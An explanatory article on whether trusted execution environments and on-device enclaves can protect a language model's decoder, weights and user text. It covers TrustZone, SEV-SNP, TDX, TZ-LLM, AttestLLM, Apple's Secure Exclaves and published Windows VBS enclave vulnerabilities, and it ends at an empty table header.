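# Can trusted execution environments and on-device enclaves keep an AI decoder secure?

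## What an AI decoder is and what a hardware enclave promises

An AI decoder turns a model's internal state into usable output. A language model's decoder produces text, one small piece at a time, while image and speech decoders produce pixels or sound. All of them have the same things to protect: an internal state, learned weights, and an output that somebody may want to read or alter. When the model runs on a phone or a PC, its decoder shares the machine with a browser, dozens of apps and a large operating system, any of which may have security holes.

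A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates chosen code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The isolated area is called an enclave. Early TEEs mostly protected cryptographic operations and copy-protected media on consumer devices, as Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues explain in *TDXRay*, a study of leaks from Intel's server enclaves. A decoder is much more demanding to run in an enclave, because even a small one needs hundreds of megabytes of memory and has to accept text written by strangers.

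### One token through the decoder

Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that Meta released in September 2024, is a convenient example because its sizes are public. Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, reports 1.23 billion weights and lists writing assistants on phones among the model's uses. The internal dimensions used below come from the configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models.

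Suppose a user types "My appointment at the clinic is on" and the model has to continue.

1. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up the number of each one. The vocabulary has 128,256 entries.
2. Each token number selects one row from a large table, the embedding table. A row holds 2,048 numbers.
3. Those numbers pass through 16 transformer layers. In each layer an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a second step transforms the result. For the last token in the prompt, the final layer produces the hidden state h, a list of 2,048 numbers.
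4. The decoder multiplies h by a matrix W with 128,256 rows and 2,048 columns. The result, z = Wh, contains one score for every entry in the vocabulary.
5. The decoder turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The usual formula gives token i the probability exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T, the "temperature", sets how adventurous the choice is.
6. The detokenizer looks up the text that belongs to the chosen number, perhaps " Thursday", and the application shows it.

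The new token then goes back in at step 2, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

Step 4 takes 128,256 × 2,048 multiplications, or about 263 million, for every token of output. Llama 3.2 1B uses the same table, W, for steps 2 and 4, and it holds roughly a fifth of the model's weights. In the compressed versions Meta made for small devices, each number in W takes 8 bits, so W fills about 263 megabytes.

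The tokenizer and detokenizer usually run on the CPU. The layers and the multiplication by W usually run on an accelerator, either a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processor (NPU). Meta, however, designed its compressed versions with Arm CPUs in mind. Sampling can run on the CPU or the accelerator, depending on the software. Protecting a decoder therefore often means protecting two processors and the connection between them.

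The steps also differ in how they use memory. An ordinary multiplication by W reads the whole matrix in the same order whatever the user wrote, while the lookups in steps 1, 2 and 6 go to a location that depends on the token. Someone who could see which addresses the processor visits, but not their contents, would learn little from the multiplication and possibly a great deal from the lookups. Hornetz and colleagues targeted tokenization for this reason. It stays on the CPU even when a protected GPU does the rest.

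The key-value cache also needs protection. It is a record of every earlier token that the attention steps keep to avoid repeating work. For Llama 3.2 1B, the configuration implies 16,384 stored numbers per token (16 layers, each with 8 pairs of key and value lists, 64 numbers to a list). The software computes all of these numbers from the conversation, so they need the same secrecy.

### How a TEE works

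The first protection an enclave offers is isolation. The hardware blocks attempts to use protected memory from outside the enclave, even when they come from the core of the operating system (the kernel). Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds that a TEE has to switch off debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, because these would let an outsider watch or change the program as it runs.

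Isolation inside the processor doesn't protect data that leaves it, and most of a computer's memory sits on separate chips. Many TEEs therefore encrypt data on its way to memory and decrypt it on the way back. The keys stay in hardware registers that no software can read. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that an observer sees only encrypted contents but can still see the pattern of accesses.

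Encryption alone also doesn't prevent tampering. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes how the security processor in iPhones and Macs detects it. Whenever the Secure Enclave writes a block of memory, a dedicated engine encrypts the block and computes an authentication tag, a short code that depends on a secret key and the contents. When the Secure Enclave reads the block, the engine recomputes the tag. If the two tags differ, the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts. An attacker could still put back an old block along with its old, valid tag. To prevent that, chips since the A11 (for phones) and S4 (for watches) add a changing number to each block and protect those numbers with a tree of checks whose root never leaves the chip. This property, called freshness, means that the enclave reads only the latest version it wrote.

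Sealed storage protects data while the power is off. During manufacture, Apple burns a random number that software cannot read into each chip. The Secure Enclave can derive encryption keys from that number combined with a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the enclave's operating system. If someone replaces that operating system, the chip derives a different key, which cannot decrypt the old data. The same method could protect a decoder's weights, which must stay in a phone's flash storage between uses.

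The last mechanism, attestation, lets someone at a distance check what an enclave is running. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes hashes of the code it loads; these are the "measurements". It then signs a report containing them, using a key that the manufacturer has certified as belonging to a genuine chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a model's owner can use the report to release encrypted weights:

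1. The enclave opens a connection to a key server.
2. It sends a signed report that includes a newly made public key.
3. The server checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the program it expects.
4. If they match, the server encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key, so that only the enclave can unlock it.

A user's device can run the same check before sending a prompt, and then encrypt the prompt so that only the enclave can read it.

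A valid attestation identifies the code at launch, but that code may still contain a bug or an instruction to log every conversation. Somebody has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program. Microsoft's *Virtualization-based security (VBS) memory enclaves* (2018) explains that Windows enclaves lose their memory isolation in debug mode, and that the report therefore states which mode the enclave is in. A verifier that ignores this field would accept an enclave without that isolation. Attestation also depends on keeping the signing keys secret, because anyone who extracts one can forge reports for any program.

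### Where the boundary runs

The word "enclave" covers several designs, which differ in what they put inside the boundary and what enforces it.

A separate security processor provides the strongest isolation. Apple's Secure Enclave has its own processor core and its own small operating system, and it works in a reserved region of memory. Because it never shares its core with ordinary apps, malicious software cannot spy on it through that core. It is small and runs at a low clock speed, so it is better suited to handling keys and passcodes than to running a decoder that needs 263 million multiplications per token. Apple extends the enclave's protection to an accelerator for one job, face and eye recognition. From the A14 and M1 chips onward, the main Neural Engine has a secure mode, and the hardware resets the engine's state each time it switches between ordinary and protected work.

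Arm TrustZone, which is common in phones, divides one system into two "worlds". Mann (2018), in *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization*, dates it to 2003 and explains that software in the Normal world cannot reach hardware resources that belong to the Secure world. The phone's usual operating system and apps run in the Normal world, while a smaller operating system and a few trusted programs run in the Secure world. The two worlds generally take turns on the same processor cores. TrustZone controls access to hardware resources but does not by itself encrypt memory.

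On Windows PCs, the boundary can come from a hypervisor, a layer of software that sits beneath the operating system and controls it. Microsoft's virtualization-based security (VBS) enclaves work this way. *Everything Old Is New Again* (Watson, 2025) describes how the hypervisor's "virtual trust levels" isolate a region of memory inside an ordinary program. Microsoft tells developers that an enclave cannot trust anything that comes from the program containing it. This isolation depends on the hypervisor having no serious bugs.

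Servers use larger enclaves. Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect selected parts of one application. Confidential virtual machines, such as those built on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual computer with its own operating system, so a developer can move a language model into one with few changes to it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that this puts much more code inside the boundary than SGX does, and a flaw in any of that code may weaken the protection. The survey also describes Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which brings confidential virtual machines to newer Arm chips.

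The host, meaning the operating system or hypervisor that runs the enclave, decides when a confidential virtual machine runs and which physical memory it gets, and it carries all traffic in and out. The hardware protects the machine by limiting what the host can do with these powers. In SEV-SNP, for example, the hardware keeps a table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and only the owner may write to that page. AMD (2020) states the aim that a virtual machine reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error.

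GPU confidential computing extends the boundary to the accelerator. NVIDIA's version works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange encrypted data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. A counter changes with every message, so a replayed message fails to decrypt. When eight Hopper GPUs work together, traffic between them is unencrypted; the newer Blackwell generation encrypts it. An alternative is to attach an ordinary accelerator to a CPU enclave and let only the enclave use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider that approach "not airtight", because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

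### Four attackers and four things to protect

Whether an enclave is secure depends on whom it has to resist. Four attackers cover most of the published research on decoders.

The weakest attacker is another app on the same device, with ordinary permissions. A compromised operating system or host is far stronger because it controls everything outside the enclave. Someone holding the hardware can open the case and attach equipment. An attacker may also never touch the machine and only supply a document, picture or message that the model will process.

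An attacker may target the text (the prompt, the output and the key-value cache), the weights, the correctness of the output, or the decoder's availability when the user needs it. Here, an output is correct if the intended code and weights would have produced it from the user's input, even if it is factually false.

The phone's user wants the text to stay private and is happy to hold the hardware, but the company that owns the weights sees that user as someone who might steal them, with unlimited time and physical access to the phone.

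The table sets out what enclave designs broadly offer in each case. Individual products vary, especially in the row for physical access.

| Attacker | Text | Weights | Correct output | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another app | Covers direct reading; often excludes side channels | Covers direct reading; often excludes side channels | Covers direct tampering | Left to the operating system |
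| Compromised operating system or host | Covers direct reading; often excludes side channels | Covers direct reading; often excludes side channels | Covers direct tampering; leaves false inputs to the enclave's code | Excluded |
| Person holding the hardware | Varies; server designs often exclude attacks on running memory | Varies, as for text | Varies; server designs often exclude attacks on running memory | No protection possible |
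| Sender of inputs | Left to the model and the enclave's code | Left to the enclave's code | Left to the model and the enclave's code | Left to the enclave's code |

The bottom row looks poor because isolation does little against hostile input, which the decoder has to read. That input may steer the model into saying something harmful, or it may exploit a bug in the code that parses it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a parsing bug could let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the enclave, which would then protect the attacker's program just as it protected the original one.

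A host can send bad inputs too. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, distinguish malformed data, which triggers a bug, from well-formed data with a harmful value, such as a false clock time or chosen "random" data fed to the enclave's random number generator. Chosen random data is a practical concern for a decoder because step 5 draws a token at random. If the host could predict or choose the random numbers, it could influence which words the decoder produces without altering the model.

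### What the vendors leave out

The chipmakers' documents consistently exclude two large classes of attack from the protection promised. The first is physical attacks, especially on memory while the machine is running. The second is attacks through microarchitectural side channels. A side channel is an indirect signal, such as timing or electromagnetic emission, that reveals what a computation is doing. It is microarchitectural when it comes from the processor's shared internal parts, such as its caches.

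According to AMD's 2020 white paper, SEV-SNP protects against someone who removes the memory chips and analyses them offline, but not against someone who manipulates the memory connection of a running machine. It also doesn't protect against a host that refuses to run the virtual machine. The hardware does not specifically prevent attacks that track a virtual machine's activity through the cache, so sensitive programs need their own defences against them.

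An attacker who watches access patterns can often work out which program is running. AMD does not protect against this, arguing that the data inside a virtual machine is usually more sensitive than the identity of its software. That is reasonable when access patterns reveal only the program, but a tokenizer's access patterns depend on the words it processes, so they can also reveal information about the data.

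These positions have not changed as researchers have published attacks. One group showed that an attacker with access to the motherboard could make two memory addresses point to the same place. AMD responded in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack fell outside the published threat model. *SNPeek*, an AMD bulletin from February 2026, also placed a set of software side channels outside the threat model, though it noted that the newer Zen 5 processors close some of the leaks.

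Intel's position is similar. Researchers had used interposers, small circuits placed between a processor and its memory, to watch or alter the traffic. Intel (2025) responded that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. Some newer server chips have an integrity mode that helps against one type of interposer attack. After researchers extended another type to current memory, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) still treated such attacks as out of scope. Hornetz and colleagues report that the threat model for TDX also explicitly excludes microarchitectural side channels, although Intel has added measures that make some of them harder to exploit.

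NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and say that interposers on memory and on the CPU–GPU link should not be able to leak data. They exclude "sophisticated" physical attacks. They also say that data in the CPU's memory relies on the CPU vendor's protection, and both CPU vendors exclude interposer attacks on that memory. A buyer of the combined system therefore gets no promise of protection against interposers for data in CPU memory, which includes the text if the tokenizer runs on the CPU.

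Device makers set different limits on which physical attacks they defend against. Phone makers have to take these attacks more seriously than server makers do, because people lose phones. The *Generic threat model* for Trusted Firmware-A, Arm's reference secure firmware, includes an attacker who taps external connections and flash storage with common equipment, but not one who rewires the chip itself. Apple describes countermeasures against attacks through power use, clock signals and voltage, including circuits that halt the Secure Enclave if conditions go outside a safe range.

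Excluding some attacks is defensible, because no product resists everything and a published limit is more useful than a vague assurance. The industry's definition of the goal, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, is to make accessing the protected data uneconomic for the machine's owner. In 2020 AMD justified excluding attacks on running memory by calling them very complex and resource-intensive. That justification is weaker now, since *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the TEE.fail attack as cheap and simple, with a three-minute procedure, although the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel.

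Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." This is wrong about what the chipmakers wrote, but closer to what customers believe. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the policy research organisation RAND, repeats one company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access" without mentioning the chipmakers' exclusions.

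Excluding an attack settles who is responsible for it but does not stop it from working. It can also leave users without a fix, since a vendor that sees no vulnerability has no reason to ship a patch. Attestation produces a signed report on code and firmware, which cannot show whether someone has clipped a circuit onto the memory. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and notes that a platform's owner can identify its own machines during attestation. That might reassure a company renting servers in a guarded building, but it does not help someone when a stranger has their phone.

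Software developers have to defend against side channels themselves. AMD recommends that they avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data. A tokenizer built from ordinary lookup tables makes such accesses for every word it handles, and most developers take their tokenizer from a standard library. Hornetz and colleagues found that developers also lacked practical, general-purpose tools for measuring how much their programs leak.

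## Prototypes and products that run models inside a device enclave

Phone enclaves normally run small programs, and TrustZone usually sets aside only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory for them, according to *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3.2 1B's output table alone takes up more than eight times the larger amount.

Two projects get around this in different ways. TZ-LLM, a research prototype, runs an entire language model in TrustZone's secure world, using memory that it takes from the rest of the device and later returns. Apple's Secure Exclaves, which ship in current iPhones and a home display, run face, voice and wake-word models in an isolated part of the main processor. TZ-LLM protects a company's weights from the phone's owner, while Apple's design protects the owner's camera and microphone data from a compromised operating system.

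### Fitting a language model into TrustZone

In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker, who may well be the phone's owner, has taken over the phone's operating system and wants to copy the model. Their prototype runs llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal devices, in the secure world. The weights stay encrypted in flash storage, and the secure world's operating system releases the decryption key only to llama.cpp.

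An ordinary app in the normal world still sends the prompt and receives the answer, so the same attacker could read the conversation there. TZ-LLM does shield the key-value cache and other intermediate results, but it does so because they might help someone steal the model.

The main difficulty is memory. TrustZone's memory controller can protect eight regions, each of which must be an unbroken stretch of physical memory. Existing systems usually reserve these regions when the device starts. A compressed version of Llama-3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, needs 8.4 gigabytes, including its key-value cache and other working data. Phones have at most 24 gigabytes, so permanently reserving enough for the model would make at least a third of a phone's memory unavailable to everything else.

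The system could instead claim the memory only when the user asks a question, but a simple version of this approach makes the user wait an extra 11.6 seconds on the test hardware. Initialising the software takes 2.3 seconds, freeing the memory takes up to 4.2 seconds and decrypting the weights takes 0.9 seconds. Most of the rest is spent reading the weights from storage. The model then needs 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt if it can use only the CPU.

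Freeing an unbroken stretch of memory is slow because Linux first has to copy other apps' scattered data elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also tested an alternative that protects scattered 4-kilobyte pages through an extra layer of address translation. It slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst while the protection was on. It also did not by itself stop other devices in the phone from reading memory directly.

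TZ-LLM keeps the unbroken regions and hides most of the delay by doing several things at once. This is possible because a language model uses its weights in a predictable order, layer by layer. For each part of the model:

1. The secure world requests more memory. Linux frees the block next to the one it supplied last, and the secure world checks the address.
2. Linux reads the encrypted weights from storage straight into this block, which is still unprotected.
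3. The secure world extends the protected region to cover the block, which shuts Linux out.
4. The secure world decrypts the weights, verifies them with a checksum and runs that part of the model. Meanwhile, the system is already fetching later parts.

Linux handles only encrypted weights in step 2, so loading them into unprotected memory reveals nothing and saves a second copy.

The CPU has to free memory, decrypt weights and do some of the model's calculations. TZ-LLM gives priority to calculations that are ready to run, and then to whatever the earliest waiting calculation needs. It also splits long preparation jobs into small pieces so it can interrupt them. With a fifth of the weights already in memory, the resulting delay was within about 10% of the theoretical minimum.

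After answering a question, TZ-LLM can keep some weights in protected memory if other apps don't need the space. It releases the last layers first, which keeps the region unbroken and leaves the early layers ready for the next question. The scheme works less well for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token, because TZ-LLM loads all the weights.

### Sharing the neural processor

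Llama-3-8B processes its prompt 12.5 times faster on the neural processor (NPU) than on the CPU. Ordinary apps also need the NPU for jobs such as recognising objects in photos, so the secure world can't have exclusive use of it.

Each world could have its own complete driver, the software that controls the device. But restarting the driver at each handover takes 32 milliseconds, and these delays would add up because a language model alternates between CPU and NPU work within its layers. The driver and the parts of Linux it relies on would also add more than 60,000 lines of trusted code to the secure world.

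Wang and colleagues instead split the driver between Linux and the secure world. Linux keeps the complicated part, which manages power and schedules jobs. The secure world gets about 1,000 lines of code that start a job and handle its completion. For every protected job, the secure world puts an empty "shadow" job in Linux's queue. When the shadow job's turn comes, Linux hands the NPU over to the secure world.

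The secure driver then blocks Linux's access to the NPU's controls and waits for any unfinished job to end before letting the NPU reach protected memory. Otherwise, a job that Linux had started earlier could read the weights. Linux might also try to run a protected job twice or out of order, so the secure driver gives each job a sequence number and checks it before starting the job.

### What full protection costs

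Wang and colleagues measured how long a user waits for the first token and how fast the model decodes after that. They tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on three sets of realistic tasks, and measured decoding speed separately with a fixed-length prompt. The table compares TZ-LLM with three alternatives.

| Alternative | TZ-LLM's time to first token | TZ-LLM's decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
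| Protected model, CPU only, simple loading | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| Unprotected model, loaded from storage for each request | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Unprotected model, already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer on two task sets; 2.5–3.7× overhead on short chats | 1.3–4.9% slower |

Once the weights are loaded, running inside the enclave reduces decoding speed by about 5% at worst. The NPU speeds up decoding much less than prompt processing, because the model generates one token at a time and leaves much of the NPU idle. Almost all of the added delay comes at the start, while the weights load. It is most noticeable with short prompts, because there is little prompt processing to overlap with the loading.

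TZ-LLM also slows other apps. Scores on Geekbench, a standard test of processor speed, fell by up to 6.7% while TZ-LLM was freeing memory and processing a prompt. Image-recognition apps that shared the NPU with TZ-LLM ran up to 3.8% slower than when they shared it with an unprotected model.

These numbers come from an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and a fast solid-state drive. A phone with slower storage would probably take longer to load the weights. Wang and colleagues built the prototype only for Rockchip hardware, but they also examined the open-source driver for Qualcomm's NPUs, which are common in phones, and concluded that they could split it the same way.

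Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which supports confidential virtual machines, might eventually make some of this engineering unnecessary. Wang and colleagues expect memory encryption in such hardware to stop attackers who analyse a phone's memory chips, a protection TrustZone lacks. They note that mobile devices do not yet have hardware for confidential virtual machines, so nobody can measure how fast a decoder runs in one on a real phone.

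### Checking a model that runs outside the enclave

A phone maker may care more about preventing a model's replacement than about hiding it. Zhang and colleagues' system, AttestLLM, does this with less overhead by leaving the model in the normal world and using the enclave to inspect it. They designed it to protect against a reseller who gets hold of the device and installs an unauthorised model.

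AttestLLM uses a watermark to check the model's weights repeatedly while it runs, whereas ordinary attestation identifies an enclave's code at launch. Before the device ships, the maker slightly adjusts the weights so that each layer's response to certain secret inputs contains a device-specific string of bits. The enclave then picks a few layers at random, obtains copies of them from the normal world, runs them on the secret inputs and checks that their responses contain the right bits. If any bits are wrong, the enclave resets the device.

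Checking only some layers saves time but gives an attacker a chance to escape. Suppose that a model has L layers, an attacker has changed t of them, and the enclave samples k layers in each of r rounds. Zhang and colleagues give the probability of escaping every round as

P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, one changed layer and four layers sampled per round, the attacker escapes a single check with probability 12/16, or 75%. After ten rounds the probability is about 5.6%. At one check every 50 tokens, the shortest interval that Zhang and colleagues suggest, those ten rounds take 500 tokens. An attacker who replaces the whole model should fail the first check, because every layer in the sample is wrong.

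The formula applies only if the enclave inspects the same model that produces the output. Otherwise, an attacker could keep an untouched copy for inspections and run something else. AttestLLM uses a hypervisor to watch for changes to the memory that holds the model, but it relies on the operating system to report which memory that is. Zhang and colleagues state that they trust the operating system. That assumption is reasonable for some resellers, but it excludes attacks from a compromised operating system, which enclaves are supposed to withstand.

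Zhang and colleagues report that their scheme adds 62 times less delay and 30 times less energy use than the best earlier scheme of this type. But it protects less than TZ-LLM does, because the weights and the user's text both remain in ordinary memory while the model runs.

### Apple's Secure Exclaves

Apple described its design on 12 November 2026 in a post called "Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing". Ambient sensing means using the camera and microphone in the background to detect something relevant, such as a familiar face or the words "Hey Siri". Tsai (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes Apple's claim that the main operating system, apps and Apple itself cannot access data processed in an exclave.

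Unlike the Secure Enclave, exclaves run on the main processor and can use its full power, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How HomeView Keeps Camera Data Private* (2026). The drawback is that they share hardware with the software they are meant to keep out.

A component called the Secure Page Table Monitor separates the two. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* that the monitor has more privileges than the main operating system's kernel and enforces memory isolation. The Japanese site Mac OTAKARA's *常時マイク・カメラオンの時代に、Appleはいかにして「プライバシーの矛盾」を破綻させずに解決したのか？* adds that the monitor labels each page of memory with its owner, and that the kernel cannot change the label on an exclave's page.

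HomeView, Apple's new home display, recognises up to six people by face and voice to show each their own calendar and messages. Mac OTAKARA describes several exclaves that divide this work. A camera exclave finds and crops faces in the video, while an audio exclave removes echo from the sound. A person-recognition exclave then runs the face and voice models on the Neural Engine, Apple's NPU, where these jobs have their own isolated queue. It compares the results with a database of enrolled people.

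The main operating system first receives a signal that somebody may be present, and later receives an identifier for the person, their position and a confidence score. It never receives the images or sound used for recognition, which the exclaves discard.

"Hey Siri" on the iPhone 18 Pro works differently because Siri eventually needs the user's words. A low-power processor listens for something that resembles the phrase and passes a short recording to the exclaves. A more accurate model in a Siri exclave then checks the recording. If it finds the phrase, Siri's ordinary software receives a wake-up signal but no audio yet.

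*애플, 표시등 없는 ‘앰비언트 모드’로 상시 감지…OS엔 메타데이터만 전달한다* (송, 2026) reports that the main operating system receives the full recording of a request once the microphone indicator is visible on the screen. A separate exclave checks the indicator's actual pixels, so that malware in the main operating system can't hide it. The exclaves protect everything the microphone picks up while Siri is waiting, but they do not keep the conversation with Siri secret from a compromised operating system.

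The main limit of Apple's approach for a language model's decoder is that the exclave can't protect output after it leaves. A recogniser can reduce private sound and video from a room to three small pieces of information, and Apple can restrict what leaves the exclave to those three. But a decoder's output is the private text itself. If that text has to reach a messaging app, the app and the operating system beneath it can read it, however well the exclave protected the calculation. The same problem could arise with Live Rewind, an Apple feature that uses exclaves and turns the last 15 seconds of somebody's speech into captions, because the ordinary operating system would have the words if it draws those captions.

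### How much code has to be correct

Less trusted code is generally better, and TZ-LLM's secure world contains llama.cpp and OpenSSL, a large cryptography library, as well as a secure operating system. The operating system has about 17,000 lines, and Wang and colleagues added only 112. They wrote another 1,200 lines for loading weights and about 1,000 for the NPU. The total is a little over 19,000 lines, not counting the existing code in llama.cpp and OpenSSL. A bug in llama.cpp is particularly worrying because that program holds the decrypted weights and processes prompts from the normal world. The secure operating system would stop an attacker who exploited such a bug from reaching other trusted programs, but the model would already be exposed.

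AttestLLM puts less code in the enclave than TZ-LLM does, because the full inference program stays outside. However, AttestLLM depends on the operating system, and if that is counted as trusted code, it has to trust far more code than TZ-LLM does.

Apple divides the trusted code into compartments. A microkernel, a minimal operating-system core adapted from the one in the Secure Enclave, runs at the lowest level. Mac OTAKARA reports that Apple has used formal verification on it, which means proving mathematically that the source code matches a specification. Separate exclaves for the camera, sound, storage and recognition run above the microkernel and exchange only fixed types of data, through channels set up at startup. A flaw in one exclave should therefore not automatically expose the others. The proof covers only the microkernel, so an error in the camera or recognition code could still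 leak what that exclave handles.

Apple's microkernel also has no scheduler and runs only when the main kernel gives it processor time. An attacker who compromised the main kernel could withhold that time and stop the recognition. The attacker could also tell when exclave code was running, which would help in looking for a side channel. TZ-LLM has a similar weakness, because it exposes to Linux the size of each block of weights and the duration of each protected NPU job. Wang and colleagues accept that this may reveal the model's structure, though not the values of its weights.

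The evidence for both designs is much better on performance and feasibility than on security. TZ-LLM's timings show that a phone-class chip can decode text inside TrustZone at nearly full speed, and Apple's products show that isolated recognition is practical in devices people buy. Wang and colleagues support their security claims by listing the ways the normal world could interfere and explaining which check would stop each one. This can expose a missing check, but it can't show that the programmers wrote the existing ones correctly. They also exclude physical attacks and most side channels. Apple itself audits the exclaves' interfaces to the main operating system, and outsiders have begun testing exclaves too. The security researcher Stefan Esser reports running his own code in them on the newest devices, according to a talk summary quoted in *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator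 Lights* (Tsai, 2026).

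## Software attacks on enclaves in phones and PCs

An ordinary program has to start an enclave, send it data and collect its results, and an attacker may control that program. *HPCCFA* (2026), a study of attestation, describes the usual arrangement, in which a host application runs under the normal operating system, calls a fixed set of functions that the enclave provides, and exchanges data with it through shared memory. The enclave can't open files or network connections itself, so it depends on the host for those as well.

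Someone who can't read the enclave's memory can still call its functions with carefully chosen values. These calls need particular care on Windows because the host program cannot read or change the enclave's memory, but by default the enclave can access all of the host's, according to text/plain's *The Blind Doorkeeper Problem, or, Why Enclaves are Tricky* (2024). The host can conveniently pass a pointer (a memory address), and the enclave can fetch a document from that address or write an answer there.

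The host can also pass a pointer to an address inside the enclave, whose memory the host can't read or write directly. If the enclave doesn't check the pointer, it may overwrite its own data or copy a secret out.

A careful enclave therefore tests each pointer before using it. Suppose that the enclave starts at address B and is S bytes long, and that the host supplies a pointer p to n bytes of data. The data lies entirely outside the enclave if

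p + n ≤ B or p ≥ B + S.

If B and S are both 1,000, the enclave occupies addresses 1,000 to 1,999, and it should reject a pointer to address 1,500.

### The SmartScreen enclave

In October 2026 the security firm Doyensec published an attack that defeated this kind of test in Windows 11. It targeted part of SmartScreen, Microsoft's phishing protection, which warns people who type their Windows password into an unsafe place such as Notepad or a fake website. To recognise the password, Windows captures it at sign-in and keeps a hashed version in a VBS enclave (The Hacker News, *Four-Byte Write and Timing Bug Let Researchers Run Code in Windows SmartScreen*, 2026). LSASS, the Windows process that handles sign-in, loads this enclave.

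Doyensec started from a small mistake in the enclave's setup function. The first time the host calls it, the function checks an address that the host supplies. The second time, it skips the check and writes a four-byte error code to the supplied address. The attacker can choose the address but not the value written. Doyensec wrote that calling this an arbitrary write "would be a huge overstatement."

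The attack turned the mistake into full control in four stages:

1. The attacker aims the four bytes at the value that the enclave uses to tell its own memory from the host's. In the example above, this would be like changing B from 1,000 to 5,000. The test still runs, but it now accepts address 1,500 as outside the enclave.
2. With the test out of action, a timing bug in another function lets the attacker wipe a chosen piece of the enclave's memory.
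3. The wipe changes where the enclave looks for one of its stored objects. This lets the attacker read and write data inside the enclave.
4. The attacker replaces the table that determines which code the enclave may run, and the enclave then runs code of the attacker's choice.

Microsoft rated the flaw "Critical", with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, though the four-byte write could reasonably seem minor on its own.

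Doyensec carried out the attack in a lab, and Microsoft knows of no use in real attacks. The attacker must already be running code on the PC and must control a program that calls the enclave, so the attack doesn't work over a network. Doyensec didn't show that the attack could be used to read or steal anyone's password.

The calling program is normally LSASS, which runs as SYSTEM, a highly privileged account that Windows uses for its own services. Microsoft designed VBS enclaves to withstand an attacker who runs as SYSTEM or has taken over the normal kernel, so the need for SYSTEM access doesn't reduce the severity of this bug as much as it would for most bugs, where an attacker with that access would already control most of the machine.

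The need for local access is reassuring for a user whose PC is free of malware, but not for a company that wants to hide a model's weights from the PC's owner.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on 8 September 2026, five weeks before Doyensec published, and says it had also found the flaw internally. The new version checks the address before the four-byte write and tightens the function that had the timing bug. The Hacker News describes an update for Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-83498* (2026), which copies the official vulnerability record, lists the older 23H2 as affected too.

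### The same mistake in other enclaves

Microsoft's Edge browser had a similar problem several years earlier. Edge comes with a small enclave, apparently for protecting its settings, that offers only three functions: setup, encryption and decryption. *Secure Enclaves for Offensive Operations (Part II)*, by Outflank, a firm that makes attack tools for security testers, reports that Alex Gough, a security researcher at Google, found that neither the encryption nor the decryption function checked its pointers. A host program could use the two together to read or overwrite the enclave's memory.

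Microsoft added the missing check, but the enclave still left the pointers in memory that the host could change. A host could supply a harmless pointer, wait until it passed the check, and swap in a dangerous one before the enclave used it. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use bug. An enclave can prevent it by first copying the values into its own memory, then checking and using only the copy. Microsoft fixed this second bug separately, under a 2024 vulnerability number.

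Two groups tried to run their own code through the old Edge enclave. Akamai, an internet security company, found that a Windows protection called Arbitrary Code Guard stopped the enclave from running unsigned code. Outflank encountered the same protection but bypassed it by stringing together pieces of code already in the enclave. It then used the enclave to hide a dormant attack program from security software, which can't inspect the enclave's contents.

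Arbitrary Code Guard would probably do even less to protect a decoder. An attacker who wants the weights needs little new code, because a decoder already contains code that decrypts weights, reads them and copies results to the host. Outflank also found that the enclave's code sat at predictable addresses, and that some of the defences Windows uses against code reuse in ordinary programs did not hinder it there.

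Pointer mistakes have continued. The table lists eight flaws in VBS enclaves with 2026 vulnerability numbers, including the SmartScreen one, and all eight require local access. The details come from four security companies: Lutra Security, STAR Labs (five entries, all titled *Windows Virtualization-Based Security (VBS) Enclave*, 2026), Rapid7 (*CVE-2026-32220*, 2026) and Action1 (*CVE-2026-83501*).

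| Flaw | Mistake | Possible result | Privileges needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
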